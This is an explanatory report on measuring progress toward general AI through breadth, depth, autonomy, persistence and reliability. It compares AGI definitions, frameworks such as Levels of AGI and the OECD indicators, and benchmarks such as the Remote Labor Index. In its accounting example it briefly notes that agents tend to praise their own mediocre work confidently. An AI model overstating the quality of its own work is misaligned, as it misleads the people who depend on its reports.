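# Breadth, depth, autonomy, persistence and reliability as measures of progress toward general AI

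## Why one number does not describe a general AI system

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. Narrow AI does one well-defined job, such as playing chess. Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in 1997 in a discussion of automated military production, and the AI researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularized it from around 2002. Several companies now say they are trying to build AGI, and people tend to ask again whether someone has succeeded when a strong new model appears.

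That is a yes-or-no question, but some researchers prefer to ask how far a system has come on several separate scales. Five of these matter most in this report: breadth (how many kinds of task a system can do), depth (how well it does them compared with a stated group of people), autonomy (how much it does without human direction, correction or approval), persistence (how long it keeps and correctly uses its goals, its context and what it has learned) and reliability (how consistently it succeeds, and how limited the harm is when it fails).

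### Definitions that disagree

The meaning of AGI has narrowed over time. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, it first meant a computer that could do anything a person could, including making coffee or fixing a car. Robotics then fell behind the rest of computing, and most of the field limited the term to tasks a person can do at a computer. More recently, some have limited it further, to most computer tasks with economic value.

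OpenAI's charter defines AGI economically, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It counts only work that somebody would pay for, regardless of how the system acquired its skill. The word "autonomous" also requires independence from human help, which many other definitions leave out. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive restated the company's mission in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, but did not define AGI.

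A second definition compares AI with the human mind. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) write in *A Definition of AGI* that an AGI must "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They borrow from the tests psychologists use on people and divide general intelligence into ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. They state that their definition concerns human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", and that their measurements do not directly predict which jobs AI will automate.

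ARC Prize, an organization that runs a series of puzzle tests for AI, rejects the economic definition as a measure of intelligence. Its *ARC-AGI Series* defines AGI as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans". ARC Prize follows the AI researcher François Chollet, who argues that skill at a known task depends heavily on prior knowledge and practice. With unlimited training data, a developer can produce a system whose high score reflects the data more than any ability to cope with something new. ARC Prize therefore tests systems on unfamiliar puzzles that require very little background knowledge, and measures how quickly they learn the rules.

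An older definition of intelligence in general underlies much of this. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered definitions from many authors, looked for recurring features, and settled on an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They regarded learning as implicit in that phrase, since an agent that cannot learn will do poorly in unfamiliar environments.

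The same system can qualify as general AI under one of these definitions and not under another. A system trained on millions of worked examples from every common office job could satisfy OpenAI's charter if it did most paid work better than people, without help. It would still fail ARC Prize's definition if it needed ten thousand examples to learn a job that a new employee picks up in a week, and it would score lower under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition if it could not recall a story from the day before. A system that learned any new game as fast as a person but knew no law, medicine or accounting could meet ARC Prize's definition and fail OpenAI's.

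*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses existing definitions of AGI to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under a definition based on task performance, but not under those based on levels of capability, human psychological testing or learning efficiency. Under the economic definition, the result was undetermined without evidence that AI was actually replacing labor. The individual results deserve little weight today because the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025 and Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone. The definitions measure different quantities, however, so better data on a system will not by itself make them agree. Public claims often don't specify a definition at all. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) notes that when two technology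 executives suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, neither specified a definition or a test.

Even if everyone agreed on one definition, a single number would not be enough. Hendrycks and colleagues score ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, scored 27% and 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information and keep it. A system with that same zero and full marks everywhere else would score 90%. Someone choosing a system for a year-long project would want to know its memory score before its total.

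### How researchers test AI systems

Most figures about AI ability come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks let researchers compare systems on equal terms, but the methods are less settled than the precise scores suggest. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from the US standards agency, describes consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

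A benchmark score can show how a system compares with people only when there is a human baseline, meaning the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. Without these details, "better than the average human" could refer to the general public or to specialists, with or without reference books, and with five minutes or a day for each question. Good baselines are scarce. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) criticizes existing efforts for leaving out parts of human cognition and for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

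Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that the top systems score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. Two systems that both score 99% may still differ a great deal on harder work.

Many current systems are agents, meaning that they pursue a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains why they are harder to test than a model that answers one question at a time. An agent calls tools, changes its environment and adapts to what it finds, and an early error can spoil many later steps. The examiner therefore has to judge the whole course of action.

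An agent's benchmark score measures a model together with its harness, the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and error handling. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* distinguishes "scaffolding", the instructions and tools that the model works from, from the "harness", the layer that runs the model and decides when it should stop, but in everyday use "harness" often covers both. The choice of harness can change a score a great deal. AGI Society reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with a standard harness and 99.9%, which nearly saturates the benchmark, with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests.

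Part of the harness's job is to handle projects too long for the model's context window, the amount of text or other data it can take into account at once. The system can use compaction, in which it condenses the earlier material and continues, or a reset, in which a new agent starts from a handoff note. Anthropic found that compaction alone was not enough for strong work on long tasks with its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model, so it used resets. The weakness of resets is that the new agent depends on what the old one put in the note.

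### An example: keeping a company's accounts

Suppose a small company wants an AI system to keep its accounts, and two products, A and B, both score 90% on the same accounting test. The test has 200 self-contained questions, each marked right or wrong. All the numbers in this example are invented. In each comparison below, A and B differ in only one respect.

Systems with the same score can differ in breadth. Keeping accounts includes recording invoices, matching them against bank statements, running payroll and preparing the tax return. If the test covers only invoices and bank statements, A and B can tie even though only B also handles payroll and tax. A company that buys A will still need a bookkeeper for those two tasks.

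Depth is how well a product performs compared with a qualified accountant. We can learn little about depth from the 90% score until qualified accountants answer the same 200 questions. If they average 97%, both products fall short, and if they average 80%, both are ahead. Even then, right-or-wrong marking gives the same credit to an adequate answer and an excellent one. Both products may record a new lease correctly, as a trainee would, while only B notices a tax relief that an experienced accountant would have claimed.

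A more autonomous system needs fewer hours of human supervision. Say the company receives 1,000 invoices a month. With A, someone must approve every entry, and with B, someone must answer questions about 20 of them. At two minutes each, supervising A takes about 33 hours a month and supervising B takes 40 minutes. Letting A approve its own entries could let errors through, because Anthropic's engineers report that agents tend to praise their own work confidently even when a human can see that it is mediocre. Hours of supervision do not directly measure what a system can do, though, because some of the supervision may be the company's choice. A cautious owner might insist on approving every payment by a system that could manage well alone.

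A and B also differ in whether they remember past decisions. In January the owner decides to spread the cost of new laptops over three years. In June the company buys ten more. B applies the January rule, but A charges the whole cost to June, which makes the profits for the two halves of the year impossible to compare. The test would not have revealed this difference, because each question came with all the information needed to answer it. A and B could even run on the same model, with B's harness recording past decisions and looking them up.

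Equal scores can mislead most expensively about reliability. Both products got 20 of the 200 questions wrong. If A's mistakes in real use are all misfiled receipts that cost $10 each to correct, 20 of them cost $200. If B misfiles 19 receipts and files one wrong tax return with a $15,000 penalty, its mistakes cost $15,190 at the same error rate.

The pattern of errors matters as well as their cost. If a system always gets foreign-currency invoices wrong, the company can learn this and send those invoices to a person. But if a system has a 90% chance of getting each month's accounts right and its failures fall at random, the company can't predict which months will be wrong. The system's chance of getting all twelve months of a year right is 0.9¹², or about 28%.

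Real products differ in several of these respects at once, so the better choice depends on the buyer. A firm with an accountant on staff who checks every tax return might accept B's occasional disasters to get its range and independence, but a sole trader with nobody to check the return probably should not.

### Where the five dimensions come from

No published framework appears to contain exactly these five dimensions. They come from several sources that define them differently and were written for different purposes.

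Breadth and depth have the longest history as a pair. Google DeepMind's 2023 Levels of AGI framework rates them separately, and Hendrycks and colleagues use the close equivalents "versatility" and "proficiency". Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* shows why the two should be kept separate by comparing pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general.

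Autonomy appears in OpenAI's charter and, as a separate set of levels, in the DeepMind framework. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) objects that the DeepMind levels describe how people choose to deploy a system, not its capacity for self-direction, the same difficulty the cautious owner raised in the accounting example.

Persistence is a newer addition. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) makes memory and persistence one of ten axes and proposes measuring it by testing the quality of a system's work after longer and longer delays. Testers then fit a curve, q(Δ) ≈ q₀e^(−λΔ), where q₀ is the initial quality, Δ is the delay in days and λ is the rate of decline. The half-life, ln 2/λ, is the time for quality to fall by half. If the accounting system answered 90% of questions about the January decisions correctly at first and 45% sixty days later, its half-life would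 be sixty days. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) uses the word more broadly, to cover durable learning, whether a system's abilities hold up under disturbance, and whether its errors shrink as it repeats a task. Other authors would classify some of that as reliability, so "persistence" scores from two different frameworks may not be comparable.

Reliability as a measure of progress comes mainly from people who test agents. Princeton University researchers told the US standards agency in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that their findings on agent reliability are directly relevant to its benchmark guidance. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, lists agent reliability among the issues that ordinary benchmark practice does not fully address.

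The five dimensions do not separately measure speed or cost, though an employer would care about both. The more serious omission is learning efficiency, the one quantity that ARC Prize thinks worth measuring. Breadth partly covers it when a test includes unfamiliar kinds of task, and persistence partly covers it when a system has to retain what it has learned. But a system could do well on all five dimensions after an enormous amount of training, and someone who shares Chollet's view of intelligence would still not call it general.

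## What the main frameworks measure

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework has two axes, breadth and depth. To build it, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (*Position*, 2023) examined nine existing definitions of AGI, from the Turing test to OpenAI's charter, and drew from them six principles that they think any definition should meet.

### Levels of AGI

The first principle is to judge what a system can do, not how, so a system doesn't have to think like a person or be conscious to count as AGI. The second is to require both generality and performance. The third is to leave out physical tasks but include metacognitive ones (monitoring and managing one's own thinking). Morris and colleagues regard learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help as prerequisites for generality.

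The fourth principle is to judge potential rather than deployment. A system that could do an accountant's job counts even if the law prohibits using it as one. The fifth is to test systems on tasks that people value in real life, even when those tasks are hard to score automatically. The sixth is to define a series of levels, like the ones engineers use for self-driving cars, instead of a single threshold.

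The resulting grid has rows for levels of performance and columns for narrow systems, which do a clearly defined set of tasks, and general systems, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks.

| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing small online tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
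| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

A "skilled adult" here is someone who has the skill being tested. To be rated Competent at English writing, a system must write at least as well as half of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

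A general system's level is the minimum it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so a few brilliant results don't raise it. Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots of September 2023 to be Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so they classed them as "Emerging AGI". They describe these ratings as approximate and based them on their own judgment, not a common test. The ratings don't cover the chatbots of 2026.

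The framework's main gap is that it has no list of tasks. Morris and colleagues also don't specify how many tasks count as "most". Suppose researchers agreed on 100 tasks, and a system matched the median skilled adult on 75 of them. The system would be a Competent AGI if "most" meant more than half, but only an Emerging AGI if it meant at least 90. Morris and colleagues expect the right share to be very high but below 100%, since people can't do everything either, and they leave the exact number to future research. They don't propose a benchmark. Nobody can list everything a general intelligence might do, so they would prefer a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding new tasks.

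The fourth and fifth principles can also conflict. Morris and colleagues put the image generator DALL-E 2 at the Expert level because it made better pictures than most people can draw. (Their own standard is stricter and would compare it with people who have learned to draw.) They say it may have been only Competent in practice, because most users could not write the prompts that produced its best work. DALL-E 2 is therefore Expert if judged by its potential, but a test that resembled everyday use would rate it Competent.

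The framework has a separate set of six levels for autonomy, which describe how people and a system divide the work. It has no such levels for reliability, which Morris and colleagues treat as part of performance. They reject an argument that the ability to attempt so many kinds of task already made the language models of 2023 AGI. They reply that if a model can write code or do mathematics but is not reliably correct, its generality does not yet come with enough performance.

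### Ten abilities from human psychology

Hendrycks and colleagues supply the list of tasks that the Levels of AGI lack, drawing on more than a century of psychological research into which mental abilities to test in people. Their ten abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human cognition into broad abilities and each of those into narrower ones. The theory is based on factor analysis, a statistical method that identifies groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. For example, if people who are good at repeating a list of digits also tend to be good at reordering one, researchers treat both tests as signs of one underlying ability.

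Hendrycks and colleagues divide each ability's ten points among narrower skills. Their scores for the two OpenAI models were as follows.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, correct usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
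| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that habit cannot solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
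| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Twelve of those points came from images and sound: six for auditory processing, four for visual processing, and two for the parts of working memory that involve pictures or several kinds of input. GPT-4 scored zero on all of these, and Hendrycks and colleagues say it could not process images or audio. Those 12 points therefore reflect new kinds of input and output as much as better thinking. Reasoning and mathematics account for another 13 points. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not improve.

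The narrower scores are often more informative. GPT-5 got nine of the ten points for general knowledge but none of the four for avoiding invented facts, which is part of the memory retrieval score. In reasoning, it earned full marks for deduction, half marks for induction, and none for adaptation, which requires working out a hidden sorting rule from feedback on each attempt.

The memory storage tests come closest to measuring what this report calls persistence. A tester might ask the system to summarize the ending of a novel draft it saw the day before, or to format a balance sheet to a standard the user explained earlier in the week. These tests check whether the system remembers facts, preferences and procedures after only a few days, but not whether it would still pursue the right goal at the end of a long project.

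Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and give examples, but they do not supply a fixed dataset with automatic marking. They argue that this makes the definition more robust, because a system can learn to pass a particular dataset without learning the skill behind it. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time, but two graders can reach different totals. The project's website is little help with newer systems, since it still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026.

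The score is also capped at the level of a highly proficient, well-educated person, which is above that of a typical graduate but well below that of the best specialist. GPT-5 already has all ten points for mathematics, so a later model that proved new theorems would score no higher in that subject.

A more basic objection is that the ten abilities come from patterns in human test results, which AI systems may not share. GPT-5 was excellent at calculus but could not remember the previous day's conversation, a combination that is rare in healthy adults. A person's good result on one test is evidence that they would do well on related ones. That inference is much weaker for a system that can have one ability without the others that usually accompany it in people. This is a reason not to read too much into a few sample questions, but it is a weaker objection to the list of abilities itself,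 since a system that lacks one of them will still struggle with work that depends on it.

### Ranking a system within a sample of people

DeepMind returned to the problem in March 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which sets out another list of ten and a procedure for comparing systems with people. The list consists of "cognitive faculties", of which eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, meaning the production of text, speech or actions
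- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting a habitual response

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that draw on several of the eight. DeepMind's researchers call the list a starting point and accept that some aspects of human cognition may not matter for AI.

Under this framework, testers first give the system a wide range of tasks for each of ten faculties. The tasks should be private, so that the system cannot have seen the answers in training, and an independent third party should audit the tasks and results. A large sample of people then does the same tasks under the same conditions, including instructions and tools. Finally, the testers calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty. The ten percentages make up the system's cognitive profile.

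The sample should be demographically representative and consist of adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high-school degree in the US). Levels of AGI (2023) instead compares a system with people who have the relevant skill, so a percentile means something different in each framework. For example, a system that drafts contracts better than 95% of adults but worse than 70% of lawyers would do very well against the 2026 sample, which would include few lawyers. Under the 2023 framework, it would fall short of Competent at that task.

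Very high rankings are hard to establish with either framework. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* uses the 99th percentile on all ten faculties as its example of an outstanding profile, and notes that a stricter test would require the system to match the best person in the sample. However, researchers can't easily estimate the uncertainty around a maximum score. Even the 99th percentile depends on very few people, since only two in a sample of 200 would rank above it. The Superhuman level in the 2023 grid, "outperforms 100% of humans", is even harder to verify because nobody can test all humans.

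The two lists of ten also differ on what to test. DeepMind's researchers want to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, partly because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together. They also want testers to judge how well a system keeps track of information over time, whatever mechanism it uses. Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious of such aids. They use "capability contortions" to mean cases where a strength masks a weakness, as when developers give a model an enormous context window because it can't store anything new. They think this is expensive and fails once a task needs days or weeks of accumulated material.

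The accounting product in the previous section looked up the January rule in its own record of past decisions. Under DeepMind's approach, this would count as remembering the rule, while Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call the record a workaround. DeepMind's approach is more useful to the company's owner, who needs consistent accounts and doesn't care where the memory is stored. But as DeepMind's researchers acknowledge, if a system can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures what the system remembers.

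The ten faculties do not include response speed, creativity or what the researchers call propensities, which are a system's tendencies, such as willingness to take risks, rather than its abilities. The researchers discuss measuring all of these separately. They also warn that a cognitive profile is no substitute for testing a system on the work it will do, and that nobody has yet shown how a weakness in one faculty affects performance in practice.

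The researchers treat unreliability mainly as one source of uncertainty in a score. They observe that a system can give "wildly different results across repetitions" of the same task, especially when the task has many steps. Their approach is reasonable when the aim is to estimate average ability. But for someone who has to depend on the system, this variation is one of the main things to know, and a profile of ten averages would hide it.

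*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* profiles three hypothetical systems and no real ones, partly because many of the tests do not exist yet. DeepMind therefore launched a contest alongside the paper on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. It offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties where it saw the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. According to one entrant's account, *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), the contest's premise is that general benchmarks mix up recall and reasoning.

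Entries closed in April 2026, and DeepMind promised results for June 1. The entrants were designing tests, so the list of winners would not show how close any AI system is to human performance. According to nocode.tech's opinion article *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, critics called one of the four grand prize winners "blatant AI slop". The article is hostile, and it is weak evidence about that entry and no evidence about the others. Still, the framework depends on good private tests, and its own procedure requires an independent audit, which a prize does not replace.

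### OpenAI's five levels and the OECD indicators

OpenAI has used a much simpler scale. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the company had shown employees five levels of progress toward AGI: chatbots, which hold conversations; reasoners, which solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate; agents, which can act for a user over several days; innovators, which help invent things; and organizations, which can do the work of a whole organization.

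Each step up the scale requires several kinds of progress at once. Moving from reasoner to agent takes more autonomy and persistence, and moving from innovator to organization takes more breadth as well. The levels also assume that abilities arrive in a fixed order. A system that worked alone for a week on badly reasoned plans could arguably qualify for the third level without having reached the second. As reported, the scale had no set tasks or pass marks for deciding such a case.

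In June 2025, the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, released a more detailed set of nine AI Capability Indicators, each with five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 covers every aspect of the matching human ability. The OECD also drafted an indicator for consciousness but left it out of the release. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales, and 25 other researchers reviewed them. The experts used their own judgment where formal tests were missing, as with creativity and social interaction.

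The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* contains ratings for the most advanced systems of November 2024:

- **Level 3:** language; creativity; knowledge, learning and memory; vision
- **Level 2:** social interaction; problem solving; metacognition and critical thinking; manipulation of objects; robotic intelligence

The ratings are so close together partly because of how the experts built the scales. They put what AI could already do at the lower levels and what it could not yet do at the upper ones, so level 3 does not mean that AI is three-fifths of the way to human ability. The OECD also acknowledges that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts.

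Each of the nine ratings records the best that the field could do in one area, and nobody had built a single system that matched them all. Creativity is rated level 3 because of systems such as AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for games like chess, but the experts considered language models typical of level 2. The robotics rating refers to delivery robots and industrial machines. The indicators are better suited to their intended use in policy than to describing a single AI system. The OECD (2026) has since mapped them to occupations to estimate which jobs are most exposed to AI.

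To earn any OECD rating, a system must show most aspects of that level "consistently and reliably". The experts applied this rule somewhat flexibly. They gave language models level 3 for language, even though the models tended to invent facts, because they met most of the other requirements. For problem solving, the experts rated them below level 3 because the same fault made them too brittle. The two ratings alone don't show how much unreliability the experts tolerated in each case.

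The OECD planned a first update for early 2026, and its *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities* lists keeping the indicators current as a priority for that year. The ratings above describe AI as of late 2024, before the reasoning models and agents of 2025 and 2026.

### How well the frameworks cover the five dimensions

In the table below, "measured" means a framework gives a dimension its own scale or score, even if no tests for it exist yet. "Mentioned" means the framework includes the dimension only as part of another score or in its discussion. "Absent" means the framework leaves the dimension out of its account of progress.

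| Framework | Breadth | Depth | Autonomy | Persistence | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI (2023) | Measured | Measured | Measured | Absent | Mentioned |
| OpenAI's five levels (2024) | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | Absent |
| OECD indicators (2025) | Measured | Measured | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities (2025) | Measured | Measured | Absent | Measured | Mentioned |
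| DeepMind's ten faculties (2026) | Measured | Measured | Absent | Measured | Mentioned |

Four of the five frameworks measure breadth and depth. Two measure persistence, one measures autonomy, and none scores reliability separately.

Some of these labels are debatable. The OECD's scale for knowledge, learning and memory could count as a measure of persistence, although level 3 mostly describes what a system knows and how well it generalizes. Hendrycks and colleagues' four points for avoiding invented facts could count as a partial measure of reliability, although they don't cover consistency across attempts or the harm an error causes. With both changes, persistence would have three measures and reliability one, both still fewer than four.

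The gaps probably stem largely from the frameworks' origins. Psychologists have long tested memory, and the two frameworks that borrow most from psychology both include some form of persistence. People normally take psychological tests alone, so there is no need to record how much help they needed. Hendrycks and colleagues also define "Self-Sustaining AI", which can operate indefinitely without people, as separate from AGI and say it could arrive before or after AGI.

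A different selection of frameworks would change the counts. For example, the ten-axis scale for autonomous AI has an axis for memory and persistence. Of the two frameworks here that measure persistence, only Hendrycks and colleagues' has produced persistence scores for real systems, which were zero for both GPT-4 and GPT-5.

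## Breadth: how many kinds of work a system can do

To measure breadth, researchers need a list of kinds of task and a rule for deciding whether a system can do each one. The same system can look broad on one list and narrow on another.

### Four ways of counting

The most familiar lists are of occupations. The US government publishes a classification of occupations and a database, O\*NET, of the tasks each involves. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses these to divide computer-based work into 55 fields. Freelance marketplaces such as Upwork have their own lists. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) chose Upwork's for their benchmark, *Remote Labor Index*, because they found that O\*NET fitted freelance projects less well. The benchmark's projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories (36%), but only 14 of the 55 fields in *Agents' Last Exam* (25%).

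Counts also depend on how finely someone divides the work. *Agents' Last Exam* includes 18 tasks that involve writing instructions for a computer-controlled machine tool, each for a different workpiece. All 18 are arguably the same kind of task.

A second approach is to count cognitive abilities. DeepMind and Hendrycks et al. each list ten. Such a list stays the same even when an occupation disappears.

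Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a list by including every possible environment. In 2007 they turned their definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ_{μ ∈ E} 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its intelligence score.
- μ is one environment, such as a particular game, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate. The sum Σ runs over all of them.
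- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

An environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with 20 bits has a weight of about 1/1,000,000. A perfect result in the second adds about a thousandth as much to the score as one in the first.

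Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can work out K for every environment. The weights also make the score a poor guide to which jobs a system can do. A program that simulated a law firm would presumably be millions of bits long, so skill at legal work alone would add almost nothing to the score. Most of the score comes from learning to do well in many simple environments, which is a reasonable idea of general intelligence.

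Chollet, in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills across some range of tasks. Without its weighting terms, his measure is roughly the average across those tasks of

G / (P + E)

Here E is the experience the system needs to learn the task, no longer a set of environments. P is the relevant knowledge it had at the start, and G is the difficulty of generalizing from what it has already seen. Suppose two systems with no useful prior knowledge reach the same skill at an unfamiliar card game. If one needs 10 practice games and the other needs 10,000, the first scores a thousand times higher on that task. Researchers still have to choose the range of tasks, as ARC Prize does with its puzzles.

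Two of these counts give very different impressions of how broad OpenAI's GPT-5 is. It scored above zero on nine of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities, but when Mazeika and colleagues tested it on 240 freelance projects, it completed only four (1.7%) to a professional standard.

Part of that gap comes from different rules for success. A system can earn a point for an ability by doing a fraction of what an educated adult can do, while a freelance project counts only if all of it is good enough to sell. Any count of breadth therefore depends on the minimum depth it requires. On the easiest group of tasks in *Agents' Last Exam*, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, earned an average of 65% of the available credit but full credit on only 38% of tasks.

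### Degrees between narrow and general

DeepMind's Levels of AGI has only two categories of breadth, narrow and general. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), the philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that generality comes in degrees. Their framework has five levels of generality, from single-task systems to fully general ones.

The objection matters more now than it did in 2023 because many commercial agents fall between the two categories. An agent that writes software, analyzes spreadsheets and drafts reports is clearly broader than a chess program, but if it can't edit a video or draw a usable floor plan, it is narrower than the workforce of an ordinary company. A scale with only two categories can't show whether next year's version can do a third of computer-based work rather than a tenth.

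Five levels are an improvement, but two people could still put the same agent on different levels if they had different tasks in mind. Benchmarks built from real work offer more detail if their samples are varied enough.

### Freelance projects: the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests whether AI agents can do work that professionals have already done, mostly for paying clients. The Center for AI Safety, a research organization, and the data company Scale AI built it. Mazeika and colleagues bought most of the projects from experienced Upwork freelancers as samples of past work. After review, they kept 240 projects, including 3D product models, architectural plans, animated advertisements, audio production and data analysis. Each project includes the brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

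Three trained evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. Agreement is easy when nearly everything fails, and two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time. The researchers also audited the AI work that evaluators had accepted, which protects better against inflated scores. They expect agreement to fall as AI systems produce more complex work.

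In the first results, from October 2025, Manus did best of the six agents, with an automation rate of 2.5%. It completed six projects worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2% of the total value, so it succeeded mainly on cheaper projects. Across all agents, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of submissions and missing or incomplete parts in 36%. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and collecting or displaying data.

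Scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, equivalent to 38 of the 240 projects, 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page also gives 15.8% for Fable 5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) dates the update to July 2026 and gives Fable 5's score as 16.1%, as does The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

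Some of the increase came from changes to the agents' setup, not just better models. The original agents had a budget of $30 per project. The newer ones had $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose developer charges more per unit of text. They also had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticized the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. Center for AI Safety researchers say this loop improved results, but they don't say by how much. In *Agents' Last Exam*, the choice of model made about three times as much difference as the choice of harness. If the same is true here, better models explain most of the rise. But that comparison covered only well-built harnesses and did not test the new RLI setup against the old one.

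An automation rate also measures breadth only imperfectly. A system could reach 15.8% by completing nearly all projects of a few kinds, or by succeeding occasionally at every kind. The difference matters to someone deciding which work to hand over. A better measure of breadth would be the number of categories in which a system succeeds at, say, half the projects. The RLI is too small for that, with an average of about ten projects in each of its 23 categories.

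These results predate GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI claims in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model leads in computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. OpenAI chose these six areas, and leading other models in them would not show how much of the work in each area Astra can do.

### Professional workflows and business software

*Agents' Last Exam* is designed to cover the whole range of computer-based work. Sun and colleagues asked more than 250 experts to submit projects they had already completed, often over days or weeks. The collection has 1,490 tasks, of which about 150 are public. Each of the 55 fields has at least one task, though some of the 1,490 still await a final check.

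Scripts do most of the scoring. Most tasks have a basic requirement, such as that a machine tool's path must not cause a collision, and a system that fails it gets zero for the whole task. A system that passes then earns a score for quality. A minority of tasks, such as those that produce video, need an AI judge, which answers narrow yes-or-no questions.

In the June 2026 paper, Codex with GPT-5.5 did best, getting full credit on 24% of the public tasks. Fable 5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, got full credit on 22%. Neither got full credit on any of the 38 tasks in the hardest group.

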